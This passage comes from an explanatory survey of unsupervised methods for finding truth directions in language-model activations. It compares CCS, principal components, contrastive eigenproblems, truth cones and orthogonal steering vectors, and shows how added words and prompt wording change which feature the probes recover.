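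Suppose 20 numbers each store the same truth value with a little noise. In a contrast pair, each number's difference is +2 or −2, plus noise of variance 0.2. The direction that averages all 20 differences has an eigenvalue of 20 × 4 + 0.2 = 80.2, and the other 19 components have eigenvalues of 0.2. A recursive search could find 20 accurate probes in this data, while principal component analysis finds one accurate direction and 19 that contain only noise.

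### Why the largest variation often tracks truth

Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2023 that the top principal component method reaches at least 97% of CCS's average accuracy. He concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the CCS loss adds little.

This is less of a coincidence than it looks. Nora Belrose noticed that the method rewards much the same things as the CCS loss, and EleutherAI, a research group, published the argument in 2024. If A and B are the scores of the two halves of a pair, then

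Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The first two terms favour directions with large scores, as the confidence term in CCS does. The last term favours directions that give the two halves opposite scores, as the consistency term does.

The part that favours large scores seems to matter more than the part that favours consistency. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes with one term of the loss at a time. On the cities dataset, probes trained with only the confidence term averaged 98% accuracy, and those trained with only the consistency term averaged 70%. The confidence term also turned the probes towards the directions along which the activations vary most. In EleutherAI's tests, on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in some contexts, rewarding variance helped and rewarding consistency hurt performance on average across all layers, though all the effects were small. Both methods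 therefore seem to find truth mainly because it is salient in these datasets.

### How accurate the first five components are

Schouten and Bloem report the accuracy of the first five components on nine datasets, again using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and two token positions. These are the results for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
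| comparisons | answer | 100% | 47% | 53% | 45% | 57% |
| comparisons | full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |
| cities | answer | 99% | 63% | 55% | 41% | 55% |
| cities | full stop | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| amazon | answer | 94% | 47% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| amazon | full stop | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| ent_bank | answer | 82% | 54% | 48% | 58% | 51% |
| ent_bank | full stop | 86% | 51% | 61% | 59% | 51% |
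| SNLI | answer | 77% | 59% | 77% | 60% | 56% |
| SNLI | full stop | 81% | 67% | 51% | 58% | 50% |
| COPA | answer | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| COPA | full stop | 49% | 46% | 53% | 48% | 65% |
| RTE | answer | 49% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| RTE | full stop | 58% | 66% | 51% | 59% | 51% |

On the other two datasets, film reviews and Spanish translations, the first component was the accurate one at both tokens.

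Of the 18 lists, 13 have exactly one component with at least 75% accuracy. That component is the first in ten lists, the second in two (cities and amazon at the full stop) and the fourth in one (comparisons at the full stop). The SNLI list at the answer token has two such components, and the COPA and RTE lists have none.

Roger found 20 accurate probes with recursive CCS, far more than the one accurate component found here. The two studies used different models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in method alone could produce a gap like this. Principal components have uncorrelated scores, so once the first component is right on 99% of the statements about cities, principal component analysis can't return another direction that gives nearly the same answers, whether that direction is a separate feature that almost always agrees with truth or a noisy copy of the first.

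### Contrastive eigenproblems

The rows for the full stop show that ranking by variance can put a direction that completely fails the consistency test above the truth direction. Suppose the two halves of a pair have unrelated scores along one direction, each with a variance of 10. Their difference has a variance of 10 + 10 = 20. Along the truth direction, suppose the scores are exact opposites, each with a variance of 4, so their covariance is −4. Their difference has a variance of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so the first direction ranks higher.

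Schouten and Bloem therefore rank directions by how much more the differences vary than the activations themselves. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the pair differences, and X the matrix whose rows are all the centred activations, from both halves. Their method finds the eigenvectors of

DᵀD − XᵀX

For a direction of length one, let a and b be the scores of the two halves of a pair. The pair contributes (a − b)² − a² − b², or −2ab, to the eigenvalue, which is the sum over all pairs. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes 18, a pair with scores of 3 and 0 contributes nothing, and a pair with two scores of 3 contributes −18. A large positive eigenvalue therefore means that the two halves usually have large scores of opposite sign along that direction. In the example above, each pair now contributes 8 for the truth direction and 0 for the unrelated one.

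This worked well on the datasets where the plain method had failed. At the full stop, the accuracy of the top direction rose from 51% to 99% on cities, from 56% to 93% on comparisons and from 53% to 93% on amazon. Like the plain method, it avoids CCS's variation between seeds.

One could instead start from the sums of the pairs, which should vary less than the activations along a truth direction. Schouten and Bloem show that this gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order. The method therefore can't distinguish between a direction that separates true and false activations and one that moves an activation from false to true.

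Schouten and Bloem also tried a version that uses the ratio of the two variances instead of their difference. Whatever the size of the scores, the ratio is 2 if they are always exact opposites, about 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always equal. But when the training set is small, many directions have a ratio of exactly 2. With 500 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, these directions generally fill a space of 499 dimensions. The ratio can't rank them, so a researcher needs more data or has to reduce the number of dimensions first. The two versions had similar accuracy, and Schouten and Bloem used the difference version for their other experiments.

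They propose using the spectrum to check a dataset. If the halves of each pair differ in just one feature, and the model represents that feature along one direction, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. This was the case on amazon, but on SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually. In general, the spectra were flatter on the datasets where CCS gave different results from different seeds. A single dominant eigenvalue is a sign that the pairs contain one strong consistent feature, but that feature need not be truth.

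### Sentiment and truth in COPA

COPA is the clearest case of a spectrum revealing a second candidate. In a typical question, a host served dinner to his guests, and the task is to choose the more likely effect, either that his guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The two halves of the contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". They differ in whether the chosen answer is correct and in everything else that distinguishes the two outcomes.

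Two eigenvalues stood out on this dataset. Predictions from the first eigenvector were right only 53% of the time, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In the other extreme cases, too, unpleasant outcomes scored high and pleasant ones low. Another question gave two possible effects of a burglar breaking into a house: the homeowners were asleep, or the alarm went off. Neither is much more pleasant than the other, and their scores were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.13.

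The first eigenvector tracks sentiment, which satisfies the consistency test whenever one outcome is pleasant and the other unpleasant. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%). Schouten and Bloem think this second eigenvector probably encodes truth.

This is close to what Burns hoped for. The search returned a short list, and a person could identify the first candidate by reading a few examples. But sentiment is easy to tell apart from truth, because people can judge which outcomes are pleasant. Reading examples would not work as well for telling truth apart from human opinion, because the most extreme examples of both would probably be obvious facts.

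### Truth and polarity

A model can also have more than one direction for truth itself. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on statements without "not" often failed on statements with it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They fitted the following equation to activations from LLaMA3-8B, using labelled statements on six topics, with and without "not":

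activation = topic average + τt_G + τp·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p, the polarity, is +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for statements without "not" and from true to false for statements with it, so it tracks whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed.

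A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, because the two always agree on those statements. The probe fails on statements with "not", where they disagree. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and two dimensions were still enough when they added statements with "and" and "or".

Vicidomini found the same split in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to statements without "not" ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98.1% of the time. On statements with "not", it did so only 7.9% of the time, so it usually ranked the false statement higher. The general direction ranked the true statement higher 95.4% of the time on statements with "not".

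Vicidomini mixed pairs with and without "not" and took the direction of greatest variation. This top candidate had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and 0.16 with t_G, so it would have misclassified most statements with "not", even though the model also had a good general truth direction.

Schouten and Bloem extended their eigenproblem to look for several such directions at once. They wrote four statements for each city, varying the country and whether the statement contained "not":

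| Statement | True? | True without "not"? | Contains "not"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon is in France | yes | yes | no |
| Lyon is in Peru | no | no | no |
| Lyon is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Lyon is not in Peru | yes | no | yes |

In the differences between all six pairs of these statements, the first eigenvector separated the statements by truth, the second by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether they contained "not". So three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 together encode truth and polarity. The first two correspond to t_G and t_P.

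The experiment's design limits this count to about three. The four activations for each city can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so if those differences are similar across cities, no fourth direction can stand out. Varying another yes/no property would give eight statements per city and allow up to seven directions. The result shows that Llama-2 represents all three distinctions linearly, but it doesn't rule out others.

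Only some of these directions are candidates for any given set of contrast pairs. If the halves of each pair name different countries, the statement's truth and its truth with "not" removed both change between them, and either would satisfy a probe that only has to be consistent. If the halves differ only in "not", the truth with "not" removed stays the same, so it is not a candidate.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" on 16 models and found that their directions were not exact opposites. The two directions spanned an effective 1.73 dimensions for one type of probe and 1.93 for another. Two directions can't span more than two dimensions, and separately trained probes rarely line up exactly, so this is weak evidence for a second truth-like feature.

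### How many dimensions a supervised probe can use

If a model has only one truth direction, a probe that can use every dimension should do no better than the top component. Vicidomini tested this in July 2026 on 14 models with fewer than four billion parameters, using 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of facts that each have one true and one false ending. The full probe, which Vicidomini trained with labels, did better on every model. Its advantage ranged from 0.7 percentage points for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 15 points for a Granite model from IBM.

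Vicidomini's explanation is that truth takes up a single direction for facts the model has learned and more than one for facts it hasn't. Within a model family, the gap did tend to be smaller for models that could complete more of the facts, but there were exceptions. The instruction-tuned Gemma completed 34% of the facts and had a gap of 0.7 points, while the base version completed 36% and had a gap of 9.8 points.

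The gap between the top direction and the full probe was larger when datasets were mixed. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the top direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 63.8% and the full probe 84.1%, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 6 on CounterFact alone. The full probe can combine several directions, while a single direction has to work for both datasets.

Vicidomini read the activations at a full stop after each statement. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap across six models fell from 9.4 points to 1.6. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the identity of the answer word mixing with the model's judgement at that position. Reading activations at the answer token could therefore make truth look more one-dimensional than it is.

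In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted dimensions more directly in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness on TruthfulQA, then trained probes on the first direction, the first two, and so on. Every model did best with two to eight dimensions. GPT-2, for example, scored 71.8% with one dimension, 75.8% with three and 62.1% with 32. Across the 11 models, using the best number of dimensions instead of one raised the score by only 2 to 7 points.

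They also swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers in five of the models, to see how many dimensions it took to flip the prediction. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

These counts are small, but they vary across datasets even for the same model. With the same settings, the best number of dimensions for Qwen2-7B was two on one dataset, three on another, five on a third and 12 on TruthfulQA (although 12 was barely better than eight). Extra dimensions hurt because a probe with limited labels starts to fit noise, so more labels might raise the best number. Cho and colleagues point out that their method identifies the subspace but not any particular direction inside it, so the individual components have no meaning of their own.

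### From a spectrum to a count

An eigenvalue depends on the questions as well as the model. If a fraction q of a dataset's correct answers are "Yes", the variance of truth, coded as +1 and −1, is 4q(1 − q). This is 1 for a balanced dataset, 0.36 if 90% of the answers are "Yes" and 0.04 if 99% are. Another feature, such as sentiment, could therefore rank above truth in an unbalanced dataset even if the model is the same. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced datasets cause problems for CCS and other methods that use contrast pairs, though Canavan and colleagues found an exception.

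A mixed dataset has a similar problem, because the group of questions with the largest and most uniform differences can dominate the top direction. In an earlier experiment on a Qwen model, Vicidomini pooled eight categories of facts, and the top direction for the pool had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for the category of facts about continents.

The count also depends on a cutoff. If components with at least 75% accuracy count as candidates, four of Schouten and Bloem's 18 lists have no candidates, 13 have one, and one has two. At 65%, every list has at least one candidate and three have two. Someone without labels couldn't measure accuracy and would have to set the cutoff on the eigenvalues instead. A spectrum that declines gradually, as SNLI's does, has no obvious place for a cutoff. Schouten and Bloem published accuracies for only five components out of a possible 4,096, so a weak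 but accurate feature further down would not appear in their results.

When two eigenvalues are equal, the individual components aren't well defined, because any rotation within the plane they span is an equally good solution. In real data two eigenvalues are never exactly equal, but with N pairs the sampling error of each is roughly √(2/N) of its size, or about 6% for 500 pairs. If two eigenvalues are closer than that, another sample of questions could give quite different components.

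Suppose a model stores truth t and sentiment s equally strongly, each as +1 or −1, and the two are unrelated. The principal components could then be t + s and t − s. The sign of t + s matches truth when t and s are equal, but when they differ the sum is zero and its sign depends on noise, so t + s is right 75% of the time. The same is true of t − s. A researcher would see two moderately accurate candidates, neither of which the model stores as a feature. Adding the two scores would recover truth, and subtracting them would recover sentiment, which matches truth 50% of the time.

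This may have happened on SNLI, where the first and third components were both 77% accurate. The best CCS run on the same activations reached 90% and the worst 49%, close to what the sum and difference of two such components would give. Schouten and Bloem don't report how accurate the combinations were, so this is only a guess.

Truth and human opinion cause a more serious problem because they are strongly correlated. Suppose a model stores truth t and opinion h equally strongly, and people are right on 90% of the questions. The principal components are then t + h and t − h, and the first has nine times the variance of the second. The first component gives the correct answer when people are right and is zero when they are wrong. Noise makes its answers random in the zero cases, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The second component is zero when people are right and matches the truth when they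 are wrong, so its overall accuracy is 55%.

The first component is accurate and the second is close to chance, as in most rows of Schouten and Bloem's table. The model stores two features, and only the second component shows where they differ. A researcher would naturally discard that component because its accuracy is close to chance, and so count only one candidate.

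## Steering a model along several orthogonal directions

A probe only reads activations, so it can classify statements accurately using a direction that the model itself never uses. Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. A researcher chooses a layer and a vector v, then replaces each activation x at that layer with x + αv, where α sets the strength. The later layers run as usual. If this makes the model answer "Yes" to "Cats are reptiles", the later layers must respond to something along v. In a related test called ablation, the researcher projects v out of the activations instead of adding it.

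Counting the directions that steer a model can give a different number from counting accurate probes. If the activation is (y, y) but the later layers use only the first coordinate, a probe can read y from either coordinate, while steering along the second doesn't change the output.

### Truth cones

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for several orthogonal directions that all control whether a model accepts a simple statement as true. They adapted a method from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, where Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used it to study how models decline requests.

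The method searches for a cone. Take k vectors v₁, …, vₖ of length one, all orthogonal to one another. Their cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors this is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Negative weights are left out because they would push the model the other way. Every direction in the cone is supposed to work, including all the mixtures.

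Yu and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models and statements about cities, chemical symbols and kinds of animal. They asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to every statement, then trained the vectors by gradient descent towards three goals:

- Adding the vector to a false statement's activations makes the model answer "Yes".
- Ablating the vector from a true statement's activations makes the model answer "No".
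- The model's responses to ordinary instructions stay almost the same.

The labels came from the models' own answers, which were nearly always right on such easy statements. So the search has a target answer for every statement, unlike CCS.

To test a cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from it, ablated each one, and measured how many truthful answers became untruthful. These are the average percentages:

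| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models have cones of at least five dimensions, and may have larger ones, since the search stopped at five. The low figures for the small models could partly be due to poor searches. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, and some of those should score about as well as the whole cone does on average. Qwen2.5-3B therefore probably has a two-dimensional cone that scores around 79%, although the one the search found scored only 45%.

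An arbitrary direction would not have this effect. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along a random direction and along one orthogonal to their learned correctness direction, and each changed the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. In all six models they tested, the learned direction had an effect at least four points larger than the orthogonal one. Yu and colleagues also tried the cone method on sentiment and found no meaningful cone, so the method does not work for every concept.

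It is less clear that the five dimensions are five features, because by the 1/δ² bound, five orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with a single shared direction. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions hold additional structure, because in Gemma-2-9B the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean-difference direction, while the other vectors had cosines around 10⁻⁹. But two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Values as small as 10⁻⁹ look like rounding errors around an exact zero, so the procedure probably forced these vectors to be orthogonal to the mean difference.

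Both training goals could also be met by a direction that has little to do with truth and only makes the model more inclined to say "Yes", since adding it would produce "Yes" and ablating it would produce "No". Yu and colleagues found that using "true" and "false" as the answers instead made no significant difference, which rules out a direction tied to one word but not a general tendency to agree. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish a truth direction from an agreement direction, because the two should then push the answer in opposite ways.

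### More than 800 vectors for one behaviour

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) reports a much larger count for a behaviour unrelated to truth. G-W started with a vector that made a small Qwen chat model respond in Python code when added at layer 8, then trained a second vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same average activation at layer 16. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all earlier ones, as in recursive CCS.

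The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and the search returned 1,558 vectors before the rest shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, usually Python but occasionally another language such as JavaScript. Most of the vectors after about the thousandth did not. The same procedure seemed to give around 800 vectors for other behaviours too, such as setting a science problem. The similar totals suggest the number depends more on the network between layers 8 and 16 than on how the model represents code.

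One possible explanation is that all the vectors contain a small component of the same "write code" direction. With 800 orthogonal vectors, their typical cosine with that direction could be at most 0.035. But the new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, so each could still contain 0.7 units of the shared direction. The original would contain the same amount if its cosine with that direction were 0.1.

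But the result of averaging 20 vectors counts against this explanation. Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength and cancels much of the rest, so under this explanation the average should work at least as well as any single vector. Instead, it had no effect until Jacob G-W scaled it up to about the length of a single vector. The individual vectors also stopped working when shortened to 7 units.

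A nonlinear step in the network could produce this pattern. Suppose a later layer computes √(a² + b² + c²) from three numbers that start at zero, and the model writes code if the result is above 2. The vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are orthogonal, and each gives 3, so the model writes code. Their average, (1, 1, 1), gives 1.73, which is too low, but it works if scaled up to length 3. In this example, three orthogonal directions at the earlier layer all raise the same number at the later one.

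### Convergence at later layers

In a follow-up, another researcher added the code vectors at layer 8 while the model processed the question "How do I feed the cat?", and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. These were nearly parallel for most of the code vectors, less so for the last ones, and far from parallel for random vectors. Some agreement was inevitable because the search had trained the vectors to match at layer 16, but they also agreed on this new question. The hundreds of candidate directions at layer 8 therefore have roughly one distinct effect at layer 16.

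Steering vectors that point in different directions can act through the same connections in a model without being specially trained to do so. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared vectors from three standard methods for controlling whether a model declines a request. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through in later layers overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections that mattered for one vector were also enough to reproduce most of another's effect.

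Orthogonal substitutes are not always available, though. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. When they trained two more that had to be orthogonal to a successful one, neither improved the answers as much.

A researcher could apply the convergence test to a truth cone by adding each of its vectors in turn and comparing the changes a few layers later. If the changes were nearly parallel, the cone's five dimensions would look like several routes to one feature. But the comparison can also merge distinct features. If a model represents both truth and human opinion, and either can lead it to say "Yes", their effects will look alike close to the output because both favour the same word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) counts 6,310 directions in a Qwen model whose effects on the output favour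 or suppress words for true and false. Thousands of parts of a network can therefore push towards the same few words, whatever information they started from.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two orthogonal directions often weakened the other in later layers, so orthogonality at one layer didn't make the two independent. They then developed a stricter test and searched for directions that left each other unchanged at every layer. They found several, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that they were not all copies of one mechanism. Yu and colleagues report no such test for truth.

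### Similar averages and different answers

Two vectors that flip the same share of answers may not flip the same ones. If each flips 79%, the average for directions from Qwen2.5-3B's four-dimensional cone, the answers that both flip could be as few as 58% of the total.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never single out one direction. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v plus any small multiple of n has approximately the same effect as v, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well.

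Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. Adding random orthogonal vectors to a truthfulness vector in a Llama and a Qwen model changed the average truthfulness score of the outputs by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it changed the models' scores for the next word a great deal. In Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector moved these scores by 118 units, slightly more than the 113 units the original vector had moved them. The two interventions therefore had similar average effects on truthfulness, but their effects on particular outputs were far from identical.

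Steering can also miss directions that a probe reads well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used labels to train probes on many kinds of true and false statements at once, projecting out each direction before looking for the next. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the first five orthogonal directions were accurate across the kinds of statement. The team also found directions accurate on only one kind.

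Ying and colleagues then steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions worked as intended, raising the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered those odds by about 7%. They suggest that a probe may build the general direction by mixing specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. However, the general direction might steer better on other tasks, because it also had to detect answers that a model had changed to agree with a user, and this test used only factual questions.

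A perfect score on the cone test is consistent with one feature or several. In Qwen2.5-7B, every sampled direction flipped every answer, so no two directions differed on any statement. But on such easy facts, a direction for truth and a direction for human opinion could both have flipped every answer.

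## Added features and changes of prompt wording

A researcher can also look for candidate features by keeping the questions and changing the text around them. If an unsupervised probe then finds a different feature, the new text may have made the model represent something it didn't represent before, or it may have made an existing feature easier to find. Burns's plan still works if the feature already existed, because a thorough search with the original prompts would list it. But if new prompts keep creating new features, no single search can list them all.

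### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues made contrast pairs from IMDB film reviews. In the standard version, both prompts in a pair quoted the same review, but one ended by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". In the altered version, they added "Banana" to the end of both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so the added word did not indicate which prompt in a pair was true.

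With the standard prompts, CCS, k-means and the top principal component method all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the altered prompts, the accuracy of all three fell to about 50%. K-means and the top principal component method sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their seeds, split into two groups. A "substantial number" of them sorted the reviews by the added word without a mistake, though Farquhar and colleagues give no exact share.

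Both halves of a pair contained the same word, so these probes can't have detected the word alone. They most likely detected its exclusive-or with the label, as in the earlier example of questions that mention an animal.

When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the three directions of greatest variation in the activations, the reviews still separated by sentiment, but less clearly than by the added word. The added word had therefore become the stronger of two candidate features.

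The added word didn't always determine what the probes found. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick which of two topics a text is about, Chinchilla's first principal component corresponded to the correct choice and its second to the added word. K-means and the top principal component method therefore gave mostly correct answers, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, although its CCS probes also split between the two features. On T5-11B, the same model without that training, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on DBpedia even with the standard prompts, but a probe trained with labels could still solve the task.

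Adding "Banana" to the data is artificial, but real data can contain similar patterns by accident. In an online post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose questions all happen to begin with "What" or "Why".

### Cluster normalization

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with other random words. With the words added, the top principal component method was right on 51% of the reviews and CCS on 53%. A probe trained with labels was right on 94%, so the correct answer was still easy to read from the activations.

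They then tried to remove the distracting feature before training the unsupervised probes:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. Truth has opposite signs in the two halves, so it mostly cancels out, but the added word stays.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages. It should put the reviews with one word in one cluster and those with the other word in another.
3. Centre the "positive" texts separately within each cluster, and do the same for the "negative" texts. (The method also rescales them to equal variance.)
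4. Train a probe on the results as usual.

Suppose the contrast-pair differences along the exclusive-or direction are +3 for the banana reviews and −3 for the shed reviews. They average zero over the whole dataset, so ordinary centring doesn't change them, and their variance is 9. Cluster normalization centres each cluster separately, subtracting +3 from the banana differences and −3 from the shed differences, which reduces them all to zero. Suppose also that the differences along the truth direction are +2 or −2, equally often in each cluster. They average zero in each cluster, so their variance is 4 with either method. The truth direction therefore ranks below the exclusive-or direction with ordinary centring and above it with cluster normalization.

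On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of the top principal component method from 51% to 81%, and that of CCS from 53% to 77%. It also raised average accuracy across six models, although probes trained with labels were still more accurate.

Even in theory, the method leaves more than one candidate on the list. Laurito and colleagues note that it doesn't remove features that mix truth with the added word. For example, a feature might track truth in the banana reviews and falsehood in the shed reviews. Its differences average zero within each cluster, so centring doesn't remove it, and it satisfies the consistency test as well as truth does.

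The method also depends on the clusters reflecting the distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with a prompt that mentioned a professor's answer, but the mention made no appreciable difference to CCS or the top principal component method. This may be because an added word produces obvious clusters, whereas whether the professor agrees with a solution depends on comparing two numbers that change from problem to problem.

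### The literal professor

The added words varied from review to review. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues put the same text before every question. Such text can't by itself distinguish one question from another, so any effect must come from how the model processes the question that follows.

They used TruthfulQA with three prompts:

- The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false.
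- The professor prompt began by describing a Professor Smith, who had instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
- The literal prompt gave the same instructions without mentioning a professor, to check whether the character mattered.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two prompts. K-means and the top principal component method improved most. The literal prompt helped too, so the improvement didn't depend on mentioning the professor. The differences between prompts were less consistent on the two T5 models, and most probes on T5-11B stayed near chance.

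In their post, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that "the default isn't safe". They think some features probably appear only with a specific prompt, and that a model's own knowledge may be one of these features. If so, Burns's plan would fail with the wrong prompt, no matter how thorough the search is.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat this test on TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B, but the probes varied too much for any clear conclusion, and they considered many of the questions ambiguous. They had better luck with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions:

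| Probe | Default | Literal | Professor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

Cluster normalization changed these figures by at most one point, as one would expect if no distracting feature separated the questions.

The first row is evidence against the idea that the new instructions created a truth feature. If they had, a probe trained with labels should have done worse without them, but it could read the right answers equally well with all three prompts. The literal and professor prompts did make an unsupervised probe more likely to find the right answers. The plots of the activations fit this explanation, since those two prompts brought the separation between true and false slightly closer to the first principal component.

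Laurito and colleagues instead think the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature itself, because a model imitating a careful expert may represent different knowledge. But that makes it hard to explain why the labelled probe's accuracy stays at 81% with all three prompts. Mistral-7B's direct answers didn't improve either. They were right 72% of the time with the default prompt, 71% with the literal one and 65% with the professor one. Still, the three labelled probes could be wrong on different questions, so their equal accuracy doesn't prove that they detect the same feature.

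### Professors, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues wanted to know whether other features could distract unsupervised methods in the same way. They used Llama 3.1 8B and school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In each experiment, they picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it an extra feature:

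| Feature | What they changed | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentions a professor whose answer matches that solution | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Most methods stay within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |

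(Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views of people in the conversation.)

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This would explain why an added feature doesn't always displace truth. A language model very probably represents the tense of what it reads, so the altered solutions gave the probes another feature they might have found, but the probes mostly didn't find it. A search may therefore return fewer features than could satisfy the consistency test.

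### Two real features in competition

The team then used datasets that already contained two competing features, so they only had to change the prompt's wording. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the data. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labeled for several kinds of incivility, including toxicity and sexual explicitness.

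When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The team then changed the prompt to ask whether the statement was factually correct. On Civil Comments, they similarly changed the question from toxicity to sexual explicitness. The table gives the feature that each method's answers matched better after the change:

| Method | LIAR, asked about correctness | Civil Comments, asked about sexual explicitness |
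| --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Top principal component | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Probe trained on easy labels | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| CCS combined with easy labels | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Ensembles of random probes | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Ensembles of principal components | Not political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
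| Bootstrapped prompting | Political leaning | Sexual explicitness |

The easy labels came from statements about which of two numbers is larger. Bootstrapped prompting, which doesn't use a probe, shows the model examples with labels that the model produced in an earlier round, collects its new answers, and repeats.

Political leaning seems to act as "Banana" did, except that nobody had to add it. This property of the statement is the same in both halves of a pair, yet the probes found it. Changing the request didn't make the requested feature rank first, so prompt wording gives a researcher only limited control over which feature a search returns.

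LIAR may exaggerate the problem, though. An eight-billion-parameter model often lacks the information to tell whether a politician's claim about a budget or a voting record is correct. If it mostly guesses, political leaning can be more salient than truth without being very salient. The model might also rate left-wing statements as more accurate than right-wing ones, or the reverse. A probe that matched political leaning could then have found the model's actual assessment of correctness, even though the labels don't support that assessment.

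### Mixed datasets and rare failures

Combining two kinds of question can create a distracting feature too. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, and tested the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. They hoped for confident scores on the mathematics and intermediate scores on the politics. To measure this, they calculated how much of the total variance in the scores came from variation within the mathematics:

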